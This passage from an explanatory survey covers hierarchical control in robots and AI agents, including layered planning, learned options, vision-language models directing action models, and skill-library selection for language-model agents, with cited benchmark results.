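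Dropping most of the requirement that the layers agree splits the problem into three parts. A decision layer picks the cells, a planning layer finds a path through them, and a feedback layer steers the robot along the path as closely as it can. Each part is much easier to solve and can run at its own speed. The decision layer rarely needs to run, while motor controllers may run more than 1,000 times a second.

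The drawback is that the robot no longer follows the path exactly, so the planner has to leave room for error. The square extends from −1 to 1 in each direction. If the robot may stray by up to 0.05, the planned path must stay between −0.95 and 0.95. The corner region starts at 0.9 in both directions, so only a planned end point of 0.95 in each guarantees arrival. If the robot could stray by 0.06, no plan could guarantee arrival. The lowest layer never overrules the layers above it, but its limits restrict what they can plan.

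The derivation assumes an exact model of the robot, no random disturbances, and full knowledge of its state. Matni and colleagues add that their split is one of many possible, and that there is no theory yet for choosing the number of layers. They show how a hierarchy can arise as an approximation to a single problem, which explains why it is practical. They don't compare it with a flat design on the same task.

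They also note that common tracking controllers come with no guaranteed limit on the error. Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, supply one for linear systems, whose response is proportional to their input. In typical applications the limit is

$$\varepsilon=\gamma\,\bar u_{\max},$$

where $\bar u_{\max}$ is the largest command that the planner may give, and $\gamma$ is a number that engineers can calculate from the models of the two layers and the tracking controller. If $\gamma$ were 0.1, for example, the planner would have to keep its commands to 0.5 or less to hold the error to 0.05. Gentler plans are easier to follow.

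When Stamouli and colleagues used the method to steer a robot through a maze, the actual tracking error came quite close to the calculated limit, so the planner needed to leave little unnecessary room. Running the tracking controller faster reduced the error. Their theorem guarantees that the robot's position is safe at every planning step and that its motors stay within their limits at every step of the tracking controller. Between planning steps, the theorem limits how far the robot strays from the planned path, but the path itself could still cross the corner of an obstacle.

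## Learned hierarchies, from options to robot foundation models

Guarantees for behaviour trees and Simplex depend on someone knowing what each part does. When a program learns its behaviours from experience, the designer may not know exactly when each one will work. If the higher level is also learned, it has to learn what the lower level can do.

Many such programs use reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward.

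Learning also weakens one level's control over another. In Brooks's robots, a suppressing wire replaced a message regardless of what the lower module was doing. In many learned hierarchies, a command is one of the lower level's inputs, and the lower level follows it only as well as it has been trained to. Engineers have to measure how well the lower level follows commands because they can't tell from a wiring diagram.

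### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a learned skill that can take many steps. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy that it follows while it runs, and a stopping condition that gives the probability of ending in each state. For example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. A higher-level policy selects an option, runs it until it ends, and then selects another. Single actions count as options that last one step.

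A small planning problem shows what options save. A corridor has doors at cells 10, 20 and 30. A robot at cell 0 wants to reach cell 30, which has a value of 1, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. The planner starts with a value of zero for every other cell and repeatedly updates them all with

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_o\,0.9^{k_o}\,V(s_o),$$

where $k_o$ is the number of steps that option $o$ takes from cell $s$, and $s_o$ is the cell where it ends. With single steps, each pass extends the correct values by one cell, so the robot's own cell gets its value on pass 30. With an option that walks to the next door, it takes three passes. Cell 20 gets 0.35, cell 10 gets 0.12 and cell 0 gets 0.04, the same value that the single steps produce.

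If the robot instead had to stop at cell 25, the door option alone could never get it there. With both the door option and single steps, the planner needs five passes to carry the value back to the door at cell 20 and two more to reach cell 0. Using only single steps would take 25 passes.

Sutton and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid of four rooms where a third of the robot's moves went in the wrong direction. They also warn that options can slow planning if a designer adds them indiscriminately.

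Their theory guarantees that if the planner has a correct model of each option, a plan made of options will achieve, on average, the value the planner calculated for it. This makes the plan's average result predictable, but a single run can still turn out differently. The calculated value may also be lower than the best possible one.

An option usually keeps control until its own stopping condition is met. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that the higher level may therefore decide at irregular intervals. A robot walking towards a door may keep going even if the door closes. Sutton and colleagues proposed checking at every step whether choosing again is worth more than continuing, and interrupting the option if it is.

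### Managers that reward workers

In 1993, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton described another kind of learned hierarchy, feudal reinforcement learning. A manager sets a subgoal, and a worker earns a reward for reaching it, whether or not that helps with the overall task.

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested a later version of this idea. Every 10 steps, the manager chose a position for the robot to reach, and at each step the worker's reward was minus its distance from that position. A worker 3 metres away would receive −3 and a worker 1 metre away −1, even if the manager had sent it the wrong way. The manager's reward came from the task.

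These separate rewards help locate a failure. If the worker reaches its subgoal and the task still fails, the manager chose a bad subgoal. This check is not possible with options when every option trains on the reward for the whole task, as in the version that Nachum and colleagues tested.

### Levels that change while they learn

A manager learns from the results of its past commands, but those results depended on how good the worker was at the time. Suppose an untrained worker fails nine times in ten when told to go through a doorway, so the manager learns to avoid that command. Later the worker could succeed nine times in ten, but the manager may not discover this because it rarely gives the command. The worker also practises only what the manager asks for. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity, because what each level is learning about keeps changing.

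Options can also lose their separate roles. Sutton and colleagues point out that single actions can ultimately do as well as any set of options, so the task's reward alone doesn't keep options distinct in the long run. One option may learn the whole task while the others go unused. Or each option may learn to stop after a single step, whenever another looks slightly better, which turns the higher level into an ordinary flat policy. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) adds a deliberation cost during training to discourage constant switching.

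### A flat agent trained on a hierarchical agent's experience

By 2019, hierarchical agents could solve problems on which flat ones made almost no progress. Nachum and colleagues investigated why, using four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk around a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside to reach a target, push a small block to a target in the open, and push a small block to a target in a maze. They trained each agent for 10 million steps and repeated the training five times.

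One possible explanation was that "go two metres left" is easier to learn about than the forces on about eight joints. To test this, the researchers trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. The shadow took 70 per cent of its training data from its own attempts and 30 per cent from the hierarchical agent's. If the higher-level commands had made learning easier, the shadow should have lagged behind even with this data. It did about as well on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, as long as it learned from rewards added up over a few steps. Flat agents had mainly lacked good experience to learn from.

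The researchers then looked for ways to get that experience without a hierarchy. In one method, five flat policies all learned the task, and one of them, chosen at random, controlled the robot for several steps at a time. In another, control switched at random between a policy that pursued the task and one that walked to random places. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks.

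Both methods keep the robot on one behavior for a while, so it travels further. A walker that picks a new random direction at each of 1,000 steps typically ends up about 32 steps from where it started. If it keeps each direction for 10 steps, it typically ends up about 100 steps away and sees much more of its surroundings.

In these experiments, hierarchy mostly helped the agent explore during training, and a flat policy could carry out the resulting behaviour about as well. The researchers measured success rates, so their results do not show which agents behaved more consistently once trained. They also did not test whether skills learned on one task help with another, where a hierarchy might be more useful. They note that other designs and tasks could give different results.

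*Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) continues the search for flat replacements for hierarchies. However, hierarchies have become more common in robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, because the higher level has knowledge that the lower one lacks. This reason is unrelated to exploration.

### Slow models that direct fast ones

These robots combine two large trained models. The higher one is usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. The lower one is an action model, which takes images and an instruction and produces movements. *GR00T N1* (2025), for example, describes an open humanoid robot model divided this way.

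In *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), the higher model sends the action model short commands in words, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". It issues a new command every second, or immediately if the user says something like "that's not trash". The action model outputs short sequences of movements at a much higher rate.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which the higher model also sends instructions in words, but on no fixed schedule. If asked to pack for a trip to London, it can look up the weather and then send the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". It moves to the next step when it judges the current one finished. The action model divides each instruction into movements that last a few seconds and can describe them in words before making them.

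In Figure AI's *Helix*, the higher model sends the action model a list of numbers instead of words. The higher model has 7 billion parameters and runs 7 to 9 times a second, while the action model controls the robot's upper body 200 times a second, according to Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*. The action model therefore makes about 25 decisions for each message it receives.

Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the 2026 successor, which has three levels. The top level reasons slowly about goals, the middle one sets targets for all the joints 200 times a second, and the bottom one handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The Decoder reports that a robot using it unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in a row without human help. This demonstration doesn't show how often the robot succeeds or whether a flat policy would have done worse.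 Boston Dynamics uses a single policy that turns images, body position and language into movements for its whole Atlas humanoid 30 times a second.

Commands in words help make control predictable, because a person or a program can read them and block a bad one before the robot acts. This is hard to do with a list of numbers whose meaning the models worked out during training. However, even a readable command is a good guide to what the robot will do only if the action model follows it.

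### Comparisons with a single policy

The most informative comparison is in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same action model on the same tasks, both alone and under a vision-language model that broke each task into commands. In simulation, a two-armed robot attempted each of 15 tasks 200 times. Short tasks required one movement of an object, such as putting a banana in a bowl, while long tasks required several. Indirect tasks included "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". A real robot also had to sort fruit onto plates of matching colours.

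| Control | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action model alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 fruits |
| Simple hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 fruits |
| Tuned hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 fruits |

The simple hierarchy helped when the robot had to combine steps or work out what the instruction meant, but not on short tasks, which the action model's training had prepared it for. Exploration can't explain this gain, because all three systems used the same trained action model.

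Some of the tuned hierarchy's lead in simulation came from exact data on which objects were touching, which a real robot wouldn't have. The real robot managed without it, but in only five trials. With different models and simulated tasks, the action model alone succeeded 43 per cent of the time, the simple hierarchy 70 per cent and the tuned one 84 per cent, so the ranking does not depend on one set of models.

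Shi and colleagues also trained a flat policy on the same data as their hierarchy, including artificial examples of complex requests. When a user asked the flat policy to clear only the yellowish things from a table, it often cleared everything, and it handled corrections poorly. The hierarchy did better, although each task had only 20 trials. The evaluator didn't know which system was running. However, the evaluator had to infer the flat policy's intentions from its movements, which makes the scores for following instructions harder to compare.

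When a human expert gave the commands instead of the higher model, the action model made almost no mistakes. Most of the failures therefore came from the higher model's commands, and a better higher model could prevent them.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a less controlled comparison. On eight long tasks, the action model alone achieved at most 44 per cent of the possible progress, while the two-level system often achieved nearly 80 per cent. But the higher-level model was also larger and could search the web, which some of the tasks required, so the gain reflects extra knowledge and tools as well as the two-level structure.

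Other results from 2026 suggest when a higher level helps:

- In *VoLo* (2026), adding one raised success on long tasks from 12.6 to 41.8 per cent.
- *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports 12.8 per cent for an action model alone and between 44 and 53 per cent under nine different higher models. Having a higher level mattered more than which model filled the role.
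- In *GTI* (2026), a planner's commands in words made no clear difference. Success was 43.8 per cent with the original instruction and 44.3 with the planner, and the results varied by about a point between training runs. The action model already did well on the easiest tasks and failed every time on the hardest, with or without the planner.

A higher level is most useful when the lower level can perform the steps of a task but can't combine them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect action model would need almost no hierarchy, but they expect future models to be good only at short commands. They tested that case with a hand-written controller that carried out short commands almost perfectly. On difficult long tasks, the controller succeeded about 95 per cent of the time under the full hierarchy, but it could fail almost every time under a poorly designed higher level.

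Hu and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence on the main reason for running the levels at different speeds, which is that reflexes must be fast. Nothing in their scenes moved unless the robot moved it, and they treated delay as unimportant.

### Lower levels that stop following commands

Training the lower level further can make the whole robot perform worse. Hu and colleagues gave a small action model extra training on demonstrations from the simulator they later tested it in. With the same higher-level model, its success on long tasks fell from 41.3 to 7.5 per cent, probably because the extra training made it less responsive to differently worded commands. In a second set of experiments, success fell from 73 to 32 per cent when they trained an action model on a single instruction.

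Hartley and Pipitone complained that a small change to a low-level behaviour forced them to redesign the layers above it. A learned action model accepts any sentence as an instruction, but the sentences that work can change with every round of training. An engineer who retrains the model therefore has to test it again with the level above it.

Retraining the lower level can also help if the training suits its role. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) starts from a hierarchy that succeeded 72 per cent of the time with an action model that had learned whole tasks. Replacing that model with one designed to work under a higher level raised success to 93 per cent. Changing only how the levels hand over control raised it from 72 to 86 per cent, and making both changes raised it to 98.4 per cent.

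Handing over control also depends on knowing when a command is complete. On long tasks, Hu and colleagues got 57 per cent success when a separate check determined whether the robot had finished, 52 per cent when the higher model took over every 8 seconds, and 44 per cent when it predicted in advance how long each command would take. Errors in 10 per cent of the checks did no harm. When the check often reported success too early, performance fell sharply, because the higher model moved on to a step that the robot wasn't ready for. Gat's three-layer robots had the same weakness.

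### Higher success with less consistent results

These comparisons report average success or progress, and a higher average can come with less predictable behaviour. If every long task in the experiments by Hu and colleagues had the average success rate, the action model alone, at 25 per cent, would score 0.24 on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure, $(2p-1)^2$, and the tuned hierarchy, at 67 per cent, would score only 0.12. The hierarchy would be far more useful, but an observer could predict the action model's result more often, because it usually fails. Both systems would score much higher if some tasks nearly always succeeded and others nearly always failed, but the averages don't show whether that was the case.

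Hierarchy has a clearer advantage in showing where an error occurred. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* sorts failures by their source. With a general-purpose higher model, 25.5 per cent of steps failed because of a bad plan or instruction, 6 per cent because the system ended a step too early or too late, and 13 per cent because the action model couldn't carry out the instruction. With a higher model trained for robotics, the figures were 9, 4 and 9 per cent. Most of the improvement was in planning, the part the designers had changed. The action model's failures also fell, perhaps because it received better instructions.

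### Training one language model to plan and act

Language-model agents can also learn to work at two levels. *HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model as both planner and executor. The model writes a list of subgoals, then acts on one subgoal at a time and outputs a marker to signal that it is finished.

To deal with non-stationarity, the training alternates between the roles. First the model writes several plans for one task, the executor tries each of them, and the training adjusts only how the model plans. Then the executor makes several attempts at the best of these plans, and the training adjusts only how it acts. Each plan or attempt gets a score relative to its group,

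$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward. If two plans out of eight succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the successful plans score 1.73 and the others −0.58. All eight had the same executor, so the difference reflects the plans. The separation is incomplete, though. Both roles use the same parameters, so an adjustment to the planner can change the executor as well.

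Jin and colleagues tested versions of a model with 7 billion parameters on simulated household tasks and online shopping:

| Training | Household success | Shopping success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Fixed number of steps for each subgoal | 88.2% | 79.8% |
| Both levels trained at once | 85.3% | 74.8% |
| Same basic method without a hierarchy | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Best flat method | 90.8% | 75.2% |

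Removing the hierarchy lowered performance on the household tasks by 14.5 points, but a better flat method came within 1.3 points of the full system, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full system's lead in shopping was larger, at about 9 points. When both levels trained at once, the hierarchy did worse than the best flat method on household tasks and no better in shopping. So a hierarchy's benefit depends heavily on how its levels are trained.

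The results don't show a general gain in consistency either. Across three training runs, the hierarchy's household scores varied more than those of the best flat method (3.5 points against 1.3), while its shopping scores varied slightly less (2.9 against 3.8). Three training runs are too few to measure variation well, and the figures show variation between separately trained models, not between repeated runs of the same model.

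If the executor takes too many steps on a subgoal, the episode ends and the planner cannot write a new plan, whereas Gat's robots could replan at a locked door. During training, the planner began adding a final step that checks whether the task is done. This check can reveal a mistake, but the plan has no steps left to correct it.

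## Skill libraries for language-model agents

Robots that follow spoken instructions often have one model directing another. Many language-model agents instead have a single model and a library of skills, which are self-contained abilities the model can call when needed. Developers add skills one at a time, as Brooks did, but he fixed their priorities in the wiring. In a skill library, no skill ranks above another, and the model chooses between them as it works.

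### From SayCan to Agent Skills

An early example is SayCan, a system Google researchers published in 2022 to control a mobile robot with a fixed set of trained skills. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a second model estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current position. The robot ran the skill with the highest product of the two estimates. Suppose somebody asks for help with a spill and no sponge is in view. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, a product of 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, a product of 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

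Voyager (2023), an agent that played the video game Minecraft, wrote its own skills. Its language model wrote a program for each new task and saved it with a description once it worked. For each later task, search software retrieved the programs whose descriptions were closest in meaning to the task.

Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025. Each skill is a folder with one required file of plain-language instructions (Li, Liu et al., *SkillsBench*, 2026). The folder may also hold scripts, templates, reference material and worked examples. Anthropic made the format an open standard that December, and Microsoft adopted it within weeks, according to O'Reilly's *Agent skills work but the research shows most teams are building them wrong*. By spring 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues had counted about two million skills, including duplicates that appeared in several sources.

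At the start of a task, the model sees only the name and a short description of each skill. If it selects a skill as relevant, it opens the instructions and follows them. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) calls this implicit routing, because the model chooses skills while also planning and doing the task.

Agents load skills in two stages because the full instructions are long. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical instruction file has about 1,200. A thousand of these files would contain 1.2 million tokens, whereas the names and descriptions of a thousand skills took only about 36,000 in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The drawback is that the model has to choose a skill before reading its instructions.

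### How much hand-picked skills help

SkillsBench measures the benefit of skills on 87 tasks, from natural science to office work, and uses automatic tests to mark each attempt as a pass or fail. Experts wrote the skills for types of problems rather than for the particular tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the ordinary software that controls when the model runs, what it reads and what it may do. Each combination attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without.

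The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7), perhaps because the models had already learned more of the relevant procedures in training. The gain also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well in two harnesses without skills, but with skills it passed 61.2 per cent of its attempts in one and 53.1 per cent in the other.

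When agents wrote their own skills before attempting a task, they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some never opened the skills they had written, some spent so much effort writing skills that they had too little left for the task, and some confidently wrote wrong instructions. Voyager, by contrast, saved a program only after it had worked.

Even the expert skills lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or only four of the 54 attempts at a task, so chance could explain it. But Li, Liu and colleagues compared the agents' steps and found plausible causes, such as skills that prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced a method the agent already used well.

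How closely an agent follows a skill also matters. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared each of 779 runs in which an agent had opened the right skill with a run of the same model on the same task without any skills. Agents did better with the skill than without it when they followed it closely, but worse when they followed it only partly. An agent that follows only part of a procedure can commit itself to an unfamiliar tool or format and then fail to use it properly.

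These gains come from skills that people chose for the task, but a deployed agent has to find the right skill in whatever library is installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence for skills has this limitation, and proposes a broader test.

### Merging a team of agents into one

Skills can also replace separate agents. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, defines a skill as

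$$s=(\delta,\pi,\xi),$$

where $\delta$ is the description used to select it, $\pi$ is the instructions for carrying it out, and $\xi$ is an external tool, or nothing if the model does the work itself. To merge a team, Li divides each agent's role into abilities and turns each ability into a skill. If one agent passed its results to another, the first skill's instructions now require output that the second skill can use.

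According to Li, the merged agent can reproduce the team's behaviour if the agents' exchanges can be put in sequence without losing information, each agent's output depends only on a history they all share, and they all use the same model. Teams that debate, keep private information or sample answers independently don't meet these conditions. A team in which a router hands work to specialists can meet them, which bears on whether a hierarchy differs in kind from a collection of skills.

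Li tested the idea on three benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For mathematics, one agent split up the problem, another solved it and a third checked the answer. The merged agent did all three in a single call to the model, under separate headings.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, team | Accuracy, merged | Tokens, team | Tokens, merged | Seconds, team | Seconds, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
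| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| HumanEval (Python programs) | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 | 11.7 | 4.6 |

Merging reduced token use by 54 per cent and time by 50 per cent on average. Most of the saving came from not repeating the task and earlier results to each agent.

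The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Li scored the Python programs only on whether their syntax was valid, so the two scores of 100 per cent don't show that the programs worked or that the merged agent reviewed its code as well as a separate critic. The merged agents also had only three or four skills and followed a set sequence, so they hardly had to choose which skill to use.

Results also depend on what researchers measure. In *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, Xu, Fang and colleagues turned a team of agents into a single skill. The effect ranged from a 28 per cent improvement to a 2 per cent decline across measures of the same task.

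### Choosing among 5 to 200 skills

Li then tested skill selection separately, using artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills in eight subjects, such as mathematics, translation and writing. GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o received a task and the list of skill descriptions, and had to answer with one skill's identifier. Both chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20 per cent with 200.

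Li fitted the results with the curve

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\alpha}{1+(n/\kappa)^{\gamma}},$$

where $n$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy in small libraries, $\kappa$ is the library size at which accuracy falls to half of $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, $\kappa=91.8$ and $\gamma=1.72$, and $\alpha$ is about 0.97. With 50 skills, the curve gives

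$$\frac{0.97}{1+(50/91.8)^{1.72}}=\frac{0.97}{1.35}\approx0.72,$$

and with 200 skills it gives

$$\frac{0.97}{1+(200/91.8)^{1.72}}=\frac{0.97}{4.82}\approx0.20.$$

For GPT-4o, where $\kappa=83.5$ and $\gamma=1.56$, the same calculation gives about 67 and 20 per cent.

The fitted curve looks more gradual than the "phase transition" Li describes, in which selection accuracy is stable up to a threshold and then drops sharply. For GPT-4o-mini, the curve gives an accuracy of 88 per cent at 25 skills, 72 at 50, 45 at 100 and 20 at 200.

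Li tested only two models, both from OpenAI, on artificial skills, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models or to real libraries. The general pattern has wider support, since *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Yubo Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, also reports that retrieval from a flat library can get worse as the library grows.

### Similar descriptions and routing in two steps

Similar descriptions caused many of the errors. Both models chose correctly every time from a library of 20 distinct skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points when the library instead had ten pairs of similar skills. The length of each skill's instructions made no clear difference, even when Li showed the models up to 300 tokens per skill.

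This experiment probably overstates the harm. The examples of similar skills in the appendix include "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", which all add numbers, although Li says that similar skills do different things, such as adding numbers and averaging them. Choosing "Compute Total" would count as an error even though it gives the right answer. With ten groups of three similar skills, GPT-4o-mini scored 37 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random within the right group.

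To reduce errors, Li had the model first choose a category, such as summation or email writing, and then one of the three skills in it. With 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45 per cent to between 83 and 85 per cent, and GPT-4o's from about 63 to 72 per cent.

Both steps must succeed, so if each were right 92 per cent of the time, overall accuracy would be $0.92^2$, or about 85 per cent. Hierarchical routing therefore needs categories that are easy to tell apart, and Li's artificial groups were unusually distinct. In a real library, a skill for charting a company's sales might belong under finance, data analysis or graphics. If the model picks the wrong category, the right skill won't be among its options.

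### Larger libraries and newer models

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems*, later tested 15 newer, leading models on 1,141 real skills instead of artificial ones. Accuracy fell with the logarithm of the library's size, dropping by about the same number of points with each doubling. In small libraries, models confused closely related skills. In larger ones, they also chose skills from unrelated families, including very general skills that they picked for many kinds of requests.

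In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) tested how adding skills to an agent's library affects its performance on complete tasks. They chose SkillsBench tasks on which a skill helped Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, then added other skills to the library.

| Library | Opened only helpful skills | Opened another skill | Opened no skill | Drop in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
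| Helpful skills only | 88.0% | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| 52 skills | 80.3% | 3.7% | 16.1% | 8 points |
| 102 skills | 64.4% | 7.3% | 28.3% | 14 points |
| 202 skills | 52.6% | 8.9% | 38.5% | 21 points |

The agents sometimes chose the wrong skill, but much more often they stopped using skills altogether. Song and Wei estimate that changes in which skills the agents opened caused about two thirds of the drop at 202 skills. The longer list may have caused the rest by distracting the model, but the estimate of this effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

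Liu and colleagues added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills to the library. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, opened 73.6 per cent of the relevant skills when the library held no others and 27.4 per cent when it held 1,000 others. In about half of the runs with the larger library, they opened none.

The models could still recognise most of the relevant skills, picking 73.9 per cent of them when Liu and colleagues gave them the same list and asked them only to choose. Reminding them to think about skills before doing the task helped less. In one run, GLM-5 planned to load three skills for a cruise-control task, opened only the first, and failed.

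On ten tasks, the researchers replaced the irrelevant names and descriptions with meaningless text of about the same length, and the models opened 63.9 per cent of the relevant skills, up from 18.6. The content of the descriptions therefore seems to interfere more than the length of the list, perhaps because each description is a small conditional instruction that the model has to track while it works.

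Li's experiment required only a choice, so it did not test this part of the problem. In SkillsBench, Li, Liu and colleagues concluded that finding skills was usually not the bottleneck, but they did not test this part either, because their agents had only the few skills supplied with each task.

More capable models also open fewer relevant skills when many irrelevant ones are present, though their final results suffer less. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 30.9 per cent of the relevant ones, down from 81.3. Its success rate fell only from 64.9 to 62.2 per cent, because it often solved the task without the skill. The success rate also hides variation between runs, because it counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

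An agent's failure to use a skill matters more if the skill contains a rule. Suppose a company puts its procedure for removing customers' names from reports into a skill. An agent that doesn't use the skill may write an excellent report with the names still in it, and a test of the report's quality would not detect the mistake.

Han and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with libraries of up to 30 skills. Most of the decline came as the library grew from one skill to ten, and agents that missed the right skill again usually opened none rather than a wrong one. The harness strongly affected some models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the right skill in 32 per cent of tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 65 per cent in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 did so about 97 per cent of the time in both.

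All these tests show a decline as the library grows, but their pass rates are not directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that SkillsBench's tasks and some of its skills changed between versions.

### Adding a skill and resolving conflicts

Skills are modular in that a developer can write or change one skill's instructions without touching any other skill. But the model reads every skill's description for every task, so adding a skill can change the agent's behaviour on unrelated tasks.

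In an example from Song and Wei, the agent had to count coins in a Mario video game. The library contained a helpful skill for this task, but the description of another skill, for extracting frames from videos, seemed to fit the request better. The agent opened the wrong skill in all 26 runs, although nobody had changed the right one.

In Bryson's ranked list of drives, a new drive at the bottom could not take control from those above it. A flat library has no such safeguard, so a developer who adds a skill has to rerun the old tests. The average effect of one skill is small. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, ten irrelevant skills reduced the share of relevant skills that the agents opened by about 6 percentage points. But a single skill can do much more harm than average on a particular task, as the Mario example shows.

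Skills can also conflict after the agent has opened them. One may require a report as a spreadsheet and another as a PDF. Neither takes priority, so the model has to resolve the conflict unless the user or the harness provides a rule. On SkillsBench, scores rose by 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills and by 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. Conflicting advice may be one reason for the smaller gain, but the two groups contained different tasks, and those with more skills may have been harder for other reasons.

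In an OpenAI forum thread, *How do you handle overlapping Codex skills in larger skill catalogs?*, a user proposes a step before each task that groups the skills that could do the same job and loads the smallest useful set. A developer could also merge overlapping skills into one document and resolve the conflicts there, but the user objects that such a document soon goes out of date and loses the benefits of separate skills.

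Software can also keep conflicting skills away from the agent. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, a library whose search leaves out any skill with an unresolved conflict, however relevant the skill is. The search always applies this rule, but it can only exclude skills whose conflicts have already been detected.

### Choosing skills before the task starts

Liu and colleagues tested a separate selection step as a remedy. A language model read the whole list of skills and passed at most five to the agent, which saw only those. With 1,000 irrelevant skills on the list, this raised the share of tasks solved within three attempts from 38.6 to 51.6 per cent. It also cut the tokens per run from about 1.97 million to 547,000, because the agent no longer had to process the whole list at every step.

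With 10,000 irrelevant skills, the list was too long for a model to read in full. The best method at that size used search software to find candidates and a language model to choose among them. *SkillRouter* (2026), which studies libraries of about 80,000 skills, points out that a separate router can read the full instructions as well as the descriptions. However, an outside router may understand the task less well than the agent does. *The Router Within* (2026) therefore uses the agent's own model to select skills, and adds skill text to the agent's working context only after the model has made a choice.

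A router that chooses skills in advance may leave out one that the agent turns out to need, because it has access to the request but not to what the agent will discover later. The tasks had an average of 2.52 relevant skills each, and with 1,000 irrelevant skills also available, the language-model router gave the agent an average of 1.78 of the relevant ones.

### Why a router governs less than a layer that can overrule

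A router picks a skill and then has no further part in the task. Suppose an agent handles customers' requests, and the router correctly picks the skill for refunds. If the agent then misreads an order and starts to refund £500 instead of £50, the router cannot intervene. A higher layer that can overrule the agent could check the proposed payment and either block it or correct the amount. The decision module in a Simplex controller can intervene in this way because it keeps checking while the other controller runs.

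The router also cannot make the agent use the skill it picked. With 100 irrelevant skills present, the language-model router selected 88.7 per cent of the relevant ones, but the agents opened only 73.0 per cent. Agents may also fail to follow a skill they have opened. In the tests by Han and colleagues, even in runs where a model had opened the skill, no model met more than 64 per cent of its requirements on average, weighted by importance. The models respected prohibitions somewhat better, but the best score was 72 per cent.

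Selecting skills limits a language-model agent less than selecting behaviours limited Gat's three-layer robots. If the sequencer did not select the pushing behaviour, the robot did not push. In a language-model agent, a skill is mostly text, and the agent acts through general tools, such as commands that read, change or delete files. An agent without a skill for deleting old files can still delete them if it has a tool that can delete files. To prevent that, a higher layer has to control the tool, whichever skill the agent is using.

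## Teams of language-model agents with and without a manager

The layer above a language-model agent can be another agent. This manager, or orchestrator, divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and may review or reject their work. In a flat team, members work separately or exchange results as equals. Li's experiments suggested that one agent with a few skills can replace a team whose members work in a fixed sequence. A team therefore has to offer something one agent can't, such as parallel work or an independent check.

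### Five arrangements on the same tasks

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, who extended it in 2026. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team:

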